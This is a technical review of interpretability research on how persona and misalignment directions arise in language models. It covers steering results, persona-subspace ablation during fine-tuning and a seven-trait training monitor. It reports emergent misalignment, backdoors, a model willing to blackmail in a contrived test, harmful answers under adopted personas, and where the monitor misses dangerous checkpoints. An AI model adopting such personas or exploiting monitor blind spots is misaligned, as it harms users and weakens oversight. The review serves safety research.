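| Trait | Source of the vector | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Same stage | +16.5 | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
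| Evil | Base model | – | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | Same stage | +16.2 | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Sycophantic | Base model | – | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | Same stage | +38.1 | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Impolite | Base model | – | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | Same stage | +5.3 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |
| Humorous | Base model | – | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

SFT made the model easier to steer toward evil, sycophancy and humour with vectors extracted from the model itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because a model that follows instructions produces better examples for extraction, not because it had become more evil. The steering effect for impoliteness fell from 38.1 to 2.5, and they conclude that polite training examples suppressed the trait.

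The base model's vector casts doubt on that conclusion, because it made the same SFT model 20 points ruder. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the comparison is imperfect, but the SFT model can clearly still be steered toward rudeness. SFT may only have made it harder to get good examples of rudeness from the model.

DPO had the most consistent influence, reducing the effect of the base model's vector for all four traits and roughly halving it for evil, impoliteness and humour. The vector and steering strength stayed the same, so the model must have become less responsive to steering. DPO used different data from SFT and always came after it, so this experiment can't show whether the method or the data was responsible.

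Reinforcement learning changed little. After it, the base model's vector for each trait had slightly less effect, while the model's own evil and impoliteness vectors had slightly more. Many of the rewards came from automatic checks, so there is no obvious reason for this training to change the model's politeness or malice much. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad behaviour could have a very different effect, as it did in OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini.

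All these figures are differences from each model's unsteered score, so they measure how easily steering can push the model toward a trait, not how evil or polite it is by default.

### Replication on Apertus-8B

Apertus-8B is a multilingual open model with a different data mix and tokenizer from OLMo-3. Its first released checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm an onset at 13 billion. The evil and impoliteness vectors already worked at that checkpoint. The sycophancy vector raised the score by a non-significant 8.5 points, and its effect first became significant at 630 billion tokens.

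Results for the finished Apertus assistant also differed between traits. Sycophancy vectors from pretraining checkpoints at 4.2 trillion tokens or later raised its sycophancy score by more than 20 points. Evil vectors raised its evil score by at most 9.2 points, and the one from the end of pretraining raised it by only 4.5. The steering strength used for evil varied between checkpoints, so the trend for that trait is hard to interpret.

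Impoliteness vectors from before 2.9 trillion tokens raised the score by less than 10 points, and most of these increases were not statistically significant. Vectors from that point on raised it by more than 20. In both model families, impoliteness vectors became useful for steering the assistant at around 3 trillion tokens. The similar timing may be a coincidence, since this was about halfway through pretraining for OLMo-3 but only a fifth of the way through for Apertus. Results from both suggest that a direction can keep changing in important ways long after it first becomes usable.

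Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested only the final assistant version of Apertus, so their findings about the separate stages of post-training come from OLMo-3 alone.

### The persona selection model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues present their results as support for a theory from Anthropic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users mostly interact with this character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah acknowledge that the idea is older, but they state it more precisely and collect the evidence.

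In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, a base model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training example acts as evidence. If the Assistant gives answer y to prompt x, the probability of a character c changes according to Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose the model begins with a 99% probability that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning and a 1% probability that it is malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to give a user insecure code without warning. The probability of malice rises to 9% after one such example, 50% after two, and 91% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, the probabilities would not change, which matches Betley and colleagues' explanation of their educational control.

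Real fine-tuning is much messier, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates these probabilities. They accept that post-training can also teach new abilities, such as the syntax for using tools. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, or that understanding it would explain everything a chatbot does.

In one of their own experiments, post-training changed more than how the Assistant speaks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to a harmless question about dice, and tails to a request for a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave substantially higher probability to the outcome leading to the task it preferred, while its base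 model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

The base model could presumably represent both tasks, but it showed no preference between them. Post-training produced a preference that affected even text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

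### The Assistant Axis

The persona selection model predicts that the Assistant should resemble characters the base model had already learned. *The Assistant Axis* tested this by mapping 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, and the researchers averaged its activations into one vector per role. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

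In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to professional roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant lay 3% of the full range from the professional end, but was much closer to the middle on the next nine directions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles.

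To see what the axis meant before post-training, the researchers extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant end made the speaker in these completions more often a therapist, consultant or friendly person, and less often someone with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly draws on helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI later.

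This supports the claim that post-training reuses existing material. It doesn't show that a base model has a default assistant, since without steering the model may continue the same opening in almost anyone's voice. The Assistant's identity as an AI also seems to be an addition to this direction.

Even after post-training, models are easily moved out of their default character. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message. Models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time when prompted to adopt a harmful persona, compared with 0.5–4.5% when asked the same questions without it.

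The researchers then limited how far activations could move away from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection of h onto v falls below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise, it changes nothing. Applying this at several layers reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The paper describes post-training as only "loosely" tethering a model to its default character. If so, a disposition can be well established in pretraining and still be a weak default.

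### Whether fine-tuning reuses neurons and features

Steering experiments can't show whether training altered the components that produce a direction. In a case study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the individual neurons of fine-tuned models with their counterparts in the original models. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream:

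contribution = a(x) · w

The activation a(x) depends on the input, while w is fixed once training ends. Fine-tuning could change when a neuron is active, what it adds, or both. Shone and Dunlap examined models with emergent misalignment, backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger), or subliminal learning, in which a model learns a trait from seemingly unrelated data written by another model. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining.

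Researchers have often doubted that single neurons can be interpreted, because many respond to unrelated inputs. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two contexts that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This makes reuse easier to understand, since fine-tuning could apply an old function in a new context. However, the fine-tuned models were trained to have particular unusual behaviours, and full post-training may create more new functions.

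Much may have changed in a model even when a persona vector can be reused. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that activations before and after SFT have very high cosine similarity, but the active latents differ significantly. A large shared component can hide such a change, just as raw cosines made misalignment directions from different datasets look more alike than they were.

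Chopra used autoencoders trained on the base model, which might describe the fine-tuned model less accurately and so exaggerate the difference. *Feature Drift* (2026) eases this concern somewhat, since its base-model autoencoders reconstructed base and chat model activations about equally well. In the chat models, some existing features had begun to respond to harmful instructions, and interventions confirmed that these features contributed to refusals. The chat models had therefore acquired their disposition to refuse largely by using existing features in new circumstances.

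### Whether post-training only adjusts the volume

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Their steering results can test this directly, because they rescale every vector to the same length before steering, which removes any difference in volume. If post-training had left the directions unchanged, the base model's vector should steer the finished assistant as well as the assistant's own vector does.

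The base model's vector steers the assistant less strongly than the assistant's own vector does. At the same layer and strength, the base model's vector raises the evil score by 11.3 points, compared with 19.4 for the assistant's own. For sycophancy, the increases are 7.1 and 20.1 points. Some of the gap may come from the format, because the base model's vectors come from stories about Alex, while the assistant answers in a chat. But the results fit the explanation that post-training partly changed the direction at least as well as the explanation that it changed only how strongly the direction is expressed.

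A model can also have a working persona vector without tending to show the trait. The final base model's evil vector worked well, but without steering, the model's evil score averaged 1.6 out of 100 across the three kinds of test. Pretraining had given it the ability to write a villain but hardly any tendency to do so after a neutral opening. To learn when a tendency forms, researchers would also need to compare unsteered behaviour across the checkpoints.

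Some evidence suggests that pretraining affects dispositions as well as abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, or behaving well, to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. This supports the importance of pretraining more strongly than a persona vector that works early, because the experiment changed the pretraining data and measured the finished assistant's behavior.

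SFT can produce new dispositions. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT but no later stage. It had traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both largely to the teacher model that had written the SFT answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Gemini may well have had representations of blackmail from pretraining, but whether it blackmailed anyone in the test depended on which teacher wrote the SFT answers.

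## A persona subspace found before fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B

If narrow fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already has, researchers should be able to find the persona before fine-tuning and show that the misalignment depends on it. Nadaf, an independent researcher, tried to do both in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by extracting a subspace from the released model, saving it, and then fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained on, which makes the result much harder to interpret.

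### Two explanations for why the lesson spreads

Nadaf tests two accounts that roughly correspond to the persona and superposition explanations discussed earlier. In the inference account, the model treats its training data as evidence about who is writing and applies its revised picture of the author to every subject. In the accumulation account, broad misalignment is a by-product of changes that help with the narrow task, without any inference about the author.

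Nadaf expects the inference account to be right if the link between bad advice and broad misalignment exists before training, and if blocking the model's representation of the author prevents the misalignment. Meeting the first condition does not by itself establish the account, because overlapping features in the original model would also link bad advice and misalignment before training, without any inference about an author.

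The accounts differ more clearly about what happens when a developer spreads a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects. The inference account predicts more misalignment than if the data covered only one subject, because an author who is wrong about medicine, money and sport looks worse than one who is wrong only about money.

### One answer, two descriptions of its author

Persona vectors come from answers that differ in content, so they can pick up differences in wording as well as in character. Nadaf avoids this by keeping the answer fixed. The model answers a question once, under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after one that describes a careful and helpful writer. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts:

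δ = h̄(reckless) − h̄(careful)

The answer tokens are identical, so δ reflects the system prompt's description of the author. This shows that the model represents the description, but not that the description would affect the model's behavior.

Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) at 24 layers, giving 288 difference vectors per domain. The four perpendicular directions that best summarise a domain's vectors form its persona subspace.

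To compare two domains with directions a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, Nadaf computes

overlap = ¼ Σ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all 16 pairs. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would average 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513, with little variation between pairs of domains.

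Nadaf describes this as 657 times the chance level, but random subspaces are a very weak comparison. Nadaf also ran the procedure with system prompts that changed the writing style, such as formal or casual, and with prompts that changed the topic:

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Overlap with the shared persona directions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
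| Random | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

Even the topic subspaces overlap almost 600 times more than chance, so most of the headline ratio is weak evidence about personas. The last column is more informative. Nadaf combined the four domains into eight shared directions for each contrast, and about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. The model therefore represents a reckless author as more than a writing style. The subspace might still represent bad authors in general, or incompetent ones. Comparing it with subspaces for other kinds of author, such as experts and beginners, would help settle this.

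### What the first training step predicts

To measure the effect of a single training step, Nadaf needed something more sensitive than a judge. For each of 75 questions, Nadaf chose misaligned and aligned answers of similar length, all written by published misaligned models, and computed the margin between them:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The margin rises when the misaligned answer becomes more likely relative to the aligned one. It also changes smoothly with the weights, so Nadaf could calculate how any small update would affect it.

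Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. At the first step it has only one gradient to go on, so this division leaves just the sign, and every weight moves by the same amount:

u = −sign(∇L)

R₁ = ∇M · u

L is the training loss, and a positive R₁ means the first step favours the misaligned answer. In the earlier comparison, insecure code gave a slightly higher R₁ than the educational control, in which the same code is supplied on request.

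The absolute level of R₁ is a poor warning sign, however. Expressed as a cosine, it was 0.019 for insecure code but 0.024 for ordinary, harmless chat, so a developer who screened datasets this way would have rejected the chat first. It rose to 0.032 when Nadaf shuffled the insecure answers so that they no longer matched their requests. The complete weight updates of three models that had become misaligned scored only 0.003 to 0.004.

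R₁, the first-step reading, was much better at predicting which questions would be affected. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on both code datasets and measured the margin at six checkpoints. Across the 75 questions, R₁ had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in margin, at both step 20 and step 375. But R₁ from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well, so it mostly predicts which questions' margins move easily, whatever the training data.

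In the insecure-code runs, the margin rose by 37.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) in the first 20 steps and by 39.5 over all 375, so about 95% of the rise came in the first 5% of training. In the educational runs, the margin rose by 34.5 and 35.0 nats over the same periods, so most of the early rise is probably a general response to fine-tuning on code rather than a sign that the model acquired a bad disposition almost immediately.

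### Predictions from activations, and the effect of learning schedules

Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning also predict which questions a model will answer harmfully afterward. They took the activations of Qwen2.5 models on several hundred to 1,414 test questions and measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, to predict a judge's harmlessness scores for the answers given after fine-tuning. The regression explained about 20% to 50% of the variance in the scores on held-out questions.

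Activations from the pretrained models worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned ones, so much of the relevant information is present before post-training. Some of it may concern the question more than the model's character. A question about hurting someone is more likely to get a harmful answer than one about dinner, and any good representation of the text would reflect that. Researchers could estimate how much the model's own dispositions add by comparing these predictions with ones based only on the wording of the questions.

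Across questions, the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned and pretrained models had an average correlation of only about 0.3, and their typical scores usually differed, so the fine-tuned models had not simply gone back to behaving like the pretrained ones.

The experiments described earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules, also suggest that the starting model and the data largely determine the outcome. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, no run with a lower training loss than another scored more than 1.5 points out of 100 higher on alignment. On the 24 standard questions, that gap had seemed to be as large as about 16 points. Runs that fitted the bad advice better were consistently less aligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on the larger set. Training less would have limited the misalignment, but only by making the model worse at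 the narrow task.

### Removing the subspace during training

For the interventions, Nadaf used a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If these directions are the columns of a matrix Q, the removal operation described earlier becomes

h ← h − QQᵀh

Nadaf applied this at every token while training the model on risky financial advice, then tested the model without it. The last column below is the share of on-topic answers that still contained bad advice.

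| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Narrow bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning of output matrices only | 26.7% | 80% |
| Same, with persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 82% |
| Same, with only the persona part of the gradient kept | 11.5% | 51% |

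None of the 2,100 answers from the models trained without the subspace was misaligned. After a second pass through the data, the misalignment rate was at most 0.02%. The result also held for a dataset of dangerous sports advice, and when Nadaf first took the part along the Assistant direction out of the subspace. This control was needed because the subspace and the Assistant direction have a cosine of 0.565, so removing the whole subspace might have worked by disrupting the model's default character.

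The random control is less convincing than its 27.5% result makes it look. It uses the same number of directions, but a random subspace contains very little of the model's normal activity, whereas the model clearly uses the persona subspace. Removing any four heavily used directions might interfere with training. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not run a control with directions matched for how heavily the model uses them.

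The loss of the narrow behaviour is a bigger problem. Nadaf required the rate of bad financial advice to change by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell by 90. Giving reckless financial advice may be part of the disposition, in which case no intervention could remove the disposition and keep the advice. Or the model may have lost the ability to represent bad characters at all. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because both columns come from the same alignment score, with different cut-offs and questions, and anything that raised the score on all the questions would lower both rates. Nadaf had a test of whether a model can still write a convincing villain on request, but did not run it on this model.

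It's also possible that the model did learn to give bad advice, but in a way that worked only while the subspace was removed. Testing the model with the subspace still removed would help rule this out.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* provides some evidence that prevention doesn't always destroy the narrow skill. It removed a single misalignment direction from Qwen2.5-32B while training the model on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. Each condition had only one training run, and the prevention was partial. Insecure code is perhaps a better test case than bad advice, though, because a model can write it without sounding like a bad adviser.

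The same study shows that the details of the intervention matter. When it trained a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the direction, the misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50%. Training probably compensated for the steering by moving the weights further toward the persona. Nadaf's projection sets the component to zero regardless of the weights, so moving them further toward the persona can't offset it.

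Removing the subspace also had a much smaller effect once the model was misaligned. In a published model fine-tuned on bad advice, removing it while the model answered reduced the misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. Either the trained disposition also affects behaviour through other routes, or removing the subspace is a weaker intervention at this stage.

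### Adding the subspace to the original model

Nadaf then steered the original model, without fine-tuning it, using the subspace's leading direction at the same three layers. The steering strength is a fraction of the typical activation length.

| Steering strength | Misalignment rate | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
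| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 5% |

Random vectors of the same length caused no misalignment at strengths up to 0.30. Misalignment fell at 0.50 only because few answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned.

At a strength of 0.30, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. Its misalignment rate depends on the counting rules, and the 700 answers give 58.3% if each counts equally and those close to the training topic are included. Under either rule, a direction taken from descriptions of a reckless author is enough to make an aligned model behave badly on unrelated questions. This is good evidence that the direction influences behavior, though the result is less surprising given that the descriptions called the author harmful.

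### Why blocking the weight updates had no effect

Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from learning to write into the subspace. At every training step, Nadaf took the gradient of LoRA's output matrix B and removed the part that lay in the subspace:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

where the columns of U are the persona directions from all three layers and I is the identity matrix. Misalignment stayed at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter.

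The two results are compatible because later layers can turn a shift in some other direction into movement along the persona subspace, as they seem to do with the convergent direction. Someone who looked for a persona vector only in the weight changes could therefore miss a change that is obvious in the activations.

Nadaf built a different set of weight directions from the updates of three published misaligned models. About 17% of a new fine-tune's output-side update, by squared size, fell within the space spanned by these directions, against 0.16% by chance. Preventing updates along them reduced the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also made the model much worse at writing villains and other bad characters on request, with the margin for such text falling from 9.3 to 3.5 nats.

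### Editing the weights afterwards

Developers might prefer to train normally and remove the bad disposition later. Nadaf tried three edits of this kind, and none removed it:

- Nadaf tried to separate the model's standing disposition from its ability to depict bad characters, and to delete only the disposition. The ability fell by at least as much.
- Subtracting the persona component from the updates of three misaligned models did not selectively reduce their misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of each update.
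- Nadaf edited six of the original model's output matrices so that they could no longer write into the persona subspace. Steering raised the misalignment margin from the same strength as before, 0.15, and slightly more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the region that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

The model had no further training, so the third result does not show the disposition growing back. The edit covered six of 96 output matrices, and the others could still write into the subspace. Steering adds the direction straight to the residual stream, and the edit was unlikely to block this because it left intact the later layers that read the direction.

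All three edits translate the activation subspace into a weight edit in the same way, so their failures are failures of that method. Nadaf also measured only margins, with no judged answers. The earlier pruning experiments chose weights differently and did reduce misalignment across domains. Nadaf's results are still a warning that a model can appear well behaved after an edit and remain just as easy to push into bad behaviour.

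### Spreading bad data over more subjects

Nadaf tested the remaining prediction by training models on about 230,000 tokens of bad data, either from one domain or divided among all four. The four-domain mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats. Adding the weight updates of four separately trained models raised it by 116 nats, and training on a similar mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.

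Nadaf takes the extra 12 or 13 nats as support for the inference account, but the advantage over the combined updates reverses to −9 nats when the margin includes the aligned answers. The judged behaviour is also inconclusive. The four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance, while a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%. Diluting bad data across subjects doesn't look like a reliable defence, but there is little evidence here that it makes misalignment worse.

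The harmless mixture also gives reason to be wary of the log-probability measurements. It raised the probability of misaligned answers almost as much as the bad mixture did, yet only 1.0% of the answers generated with it were misaligned.

### Where the subspace comes from and whether other models have it

The subspace existed before the misaligned fine-tuning, but Nadaf took it from a model that had already been through post-training. It could have formed in pretraining, as the early persona vectors in OLMo-3 suggest, or post-training could have created or sharpened it by teaching the model what an assistant should not be. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* gives evidence that a similar direction forms before post-training: a classifier detected it in the Qwen2.5-32B base model with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Steering the base model along that direction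 mostly produced incoherent text, so the representation seems to form before the model can express it as behaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice and colleagues varied the descriptions of AI in the pretraining data, also found that this ability to become misaligned is hard to remove by changing that data. All four of its models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one pretrained on extra descriptions of well-behaved AI.

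Nadaf's results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Nadaf recomputed the main removal results, but most of the 3,829 values in the paper's numerical record have not been rechecked. Qwen2.5-14B is also an awkward model for studying the original phenomenon, because insecure code misaligned it no more than the educational control did. The strong interventions therefore concern bad advice, and the evidence that the model responds to an author's intent rests on a small difference in gradients.

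Other models may not behave like this one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Repeating Nadaf's extraction and removal in a model of that size, starting from its base checkpoint, would be a much better test of whether fine-tuning generally works by reusing an existing persona.

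## Monitoring seven traits at every checkpoint

Most of the experiments so far compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but a developer would want to detect a problem while there is still time to stop training. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that measures how far the model has moved along seven trait directions every ten training steps and uses those measurements to predict the misalignment rate. On three datasets not used to set it up, the monitor classified 98% of checkpoints correctly. But it rarely gave advance warning, and it never raised an alarm for a model that was already misaligned when training began.

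### From drift to a predicted misalignment rate

The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility, power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. With their fixed directions and 115 neutral prompts, Nghiem and colleagues collected the changes in the seven projections at each checkpoint into a drift vector:

Δp(k) = (Δs₁(k), Δs₂(k), …, Δs₇(k)) / ‖h(0)‖

Here ‖h(0)‖ is the length of the model's mean activation before training. If the entry for harmlessness is −0.2, the mean activation has moved away from harmlessness by a fifth of its original length.

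They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with rank-16 LoRA, using 1,000 examples per run and three runs for each model and dataset. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, answers from a jailbroken assistant, bad medical advice and ordinary school mathematics. They used three others for testing: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. The number sequences turned out not to misalign these models. Each run had 13 checkpoints, for a total of 624 for calibration and 468 for testing.

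At each checkpoint, the model also answered 72 of Betley and colleagues' questions once each. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers are misaligned, which means at least five answers if all 72 are scorable. A single answer changes the rate by 1.4 percentage points, so the label is noisy near the threshold.

The monitor is a regression from the drift vector to the misalignment rate, fitted separately for each model:

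predicted rate = f(Δp(k))

The main version of f is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the calibration checkpoints into groups using tests such as whether the harmlessness drift is below some value. It then predicts that a new checkpoint will have the average misalignment rate of the group it falls into. The monitor raises an alarm if the forest's prediction is above 6%. Because every prediction is an average of rates from the calibration runs, the forest can't predict a rate higher than the highest in those runs.

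### One dominant axis

Nghiem and colleagues found that one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance among the 48 drift vectors from the end of the calibration runs. Harmlessness and helpfulness have the largest weights on it (0.60 and 0.52). Honesty and corrigibility have smaller positive weights, and power-seeking, confidence and sycophancy have negative ones. Fine-tuning moved the models towards the negative end of the axis, away from harmlessness and helpfulness.

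Overlap among the seven trait directions can put a high share of the variance on the main axis even if models drift at random. Suppose there were only two traits, with a cosine of 0.6 between their directions, and the drift had no preferred direction. A movement towards one trait would usually register on the other as well. The variance would be proportional to 1 + 0.6 along the combination in which both readings rise together, and to 1 − 0.6 along the combination in which they move apart. The main axis would then account for 1.6/2, or 80%, of the variance. The real trait directions had average absolute cosines ranging from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma.

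Nghiem and colleagues therefore replaced every observed drift with a random movement of the same size and measured it along the same seven directions. In 95% of these simulations, the main axis accounted for no more than 54.5% of the variance, 24 points below the real figure. They also removed the overlap mathematically:

Δp̃ = G^(−1/2) Δp

where G is the matrix of dot products between the trait directions. This reduced the main axis's share to 56.9%. Seven unrelated readings that varied equally would have a share of about 14% each.

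Both checks still depend on the chosen traits, so a third analysed the drift in the full activation space. The main direction accounted for between 37% and 78% of the variance, depending on the model, compared with at most 24% in 95% of the simulations with random drift. So fine-tuning pushes these models in a preferred direction, but correlated traits alone could have produced more than half of the headline 78.6%. The axis hardly depends on which datasets were used to calculate it. Recalculating it with any one of the four left out gave an axis whose cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.989.

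The monitor may be picking up something that accompanies misalignment, rather than the convergent misalignment direction that Soligo and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and that removal experiments have shown to matter. An earlier version of Nghiem and colleagues' paper extracted the seven traits from the same model and found that only 0.34% of the convergent direction's squared length lay in the space they span, about what a random direction would give. Nghiem and colleagues also read the model's activations just before it answers, which could account for some of the difference.

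### Why the size of the drift is not enough

On Llama and Gemma, harmless and harmful training moved the model in nearly the same direction, and the harmful runs generally went further. This suggests a simple monitor that raises an alarm once the model has moved far enough along the dominant axis.

Reducing the seven trait readings to a single position along an axis can hide differences between runs. Two Llama runs, one trained on insecure code and the other on subtly wrong advice, both ended about 0.49 along the axis. The insecure-code run had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, below the danger threshold, while the wrong-advice run had a rate of 29.2%. The seven separate readings did differ between the two runs.

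On the test datasets, a random forest that used only this number missed 41 dangerous checkpoints, 35 of them on Llama. It worked tolerably on the other three models. A developer who had tested it only on Mistral, where it missed three, would have had little reason to expect it to do so badly on Llama.

### Error rates on new datasets

Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous and 251 were safe. The seven-trait monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the safe ones (2.0%).

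| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| Evil persona vector | 8 | 64 |
| Position on the dominant axis | 41 | 12 |
| Total distance moved by the mean activation | 52 | 5 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 256 latents | 69 | 50 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the evil persona vector with Chen and colleagues' prompts and filters. It caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but almost a quarter of its 273 alarms were false. A different regression reduced the false alarms to 21 but missed 32 dangerous checkpoints. The comparison slightly favours the seven traits, because the persona measurement used only 20 prompts. The persona vector clearly contains a good deal of information about misalignment, and it did much better than the training loss.

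To test whether any seven directions would have done as well, Nghiem and colleagues also tried seven unrelated to safety, such as verbosity, formality and humour, and seven random ones. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper, in which a 5% threshold classed 223 checkpoints as dangerous. The trait monitor missed 5 of these, the monitor using stylistic directions missed 73, and those using random directions missed 83 on average. The trait monitor is therefore unlikely to be detecting just any sufficiently large change.

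The result also holds with a different judge and a different test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, all 36 final test checkpoints kept the same safe or dangerous label. Nghiem and colleagues also ran a separate set of 140 questions with different scoring rules, and the monitor's decisions agreed with that test on 96.4% of checkpoints.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of regression. With the same seven readings, a linear regression missed 36 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 53 safe ones. Gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, missed 5 and flagged 29. In cross-validation on the calibration data, all three methods were within about a point of each other in balanced accuracy, which weights the dangerous and safe classes equally, and gradient boosting was slightly better than the random forest at ranking checkpoints by danger. A developer could reasonably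 have chosen gradient boosting on that basis and had almost six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

#### Whether seven traits are necessary

Monitoring honesty alone missed 6 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints. Monitoring honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together produced exactly the same error counts as monitoring all seven traits. Most of the seven readings are therefore redundant for detection, at least on this test.

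Choosing the right traits beforehand is harder. The set of harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking had the best worst-case performance of any three traits on the calibration data, but it missed 63 dangerous checkpoints on the test data, including every one from Llama. Rankings of the traits by usefulness also showed almost no agreement between models. Keeping all seven takes little extra work and avoids the risk of choosing the wrong ones, but the monitor's success doesn't show that each reading measures an important part of misalignment.

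#### How demanding the test is

All 12 runs on number sequences stayed below the danger threshold, and all 24 runs on bad advice crossed it. The number runs therefore supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. These 156 were easy to classify because training on number sequences changes the models very little. The other 95 came from early in the bad-advice runs, before they crossed the threshold. All five false alarms were among these harder checkpoints, a rate of about 5%.

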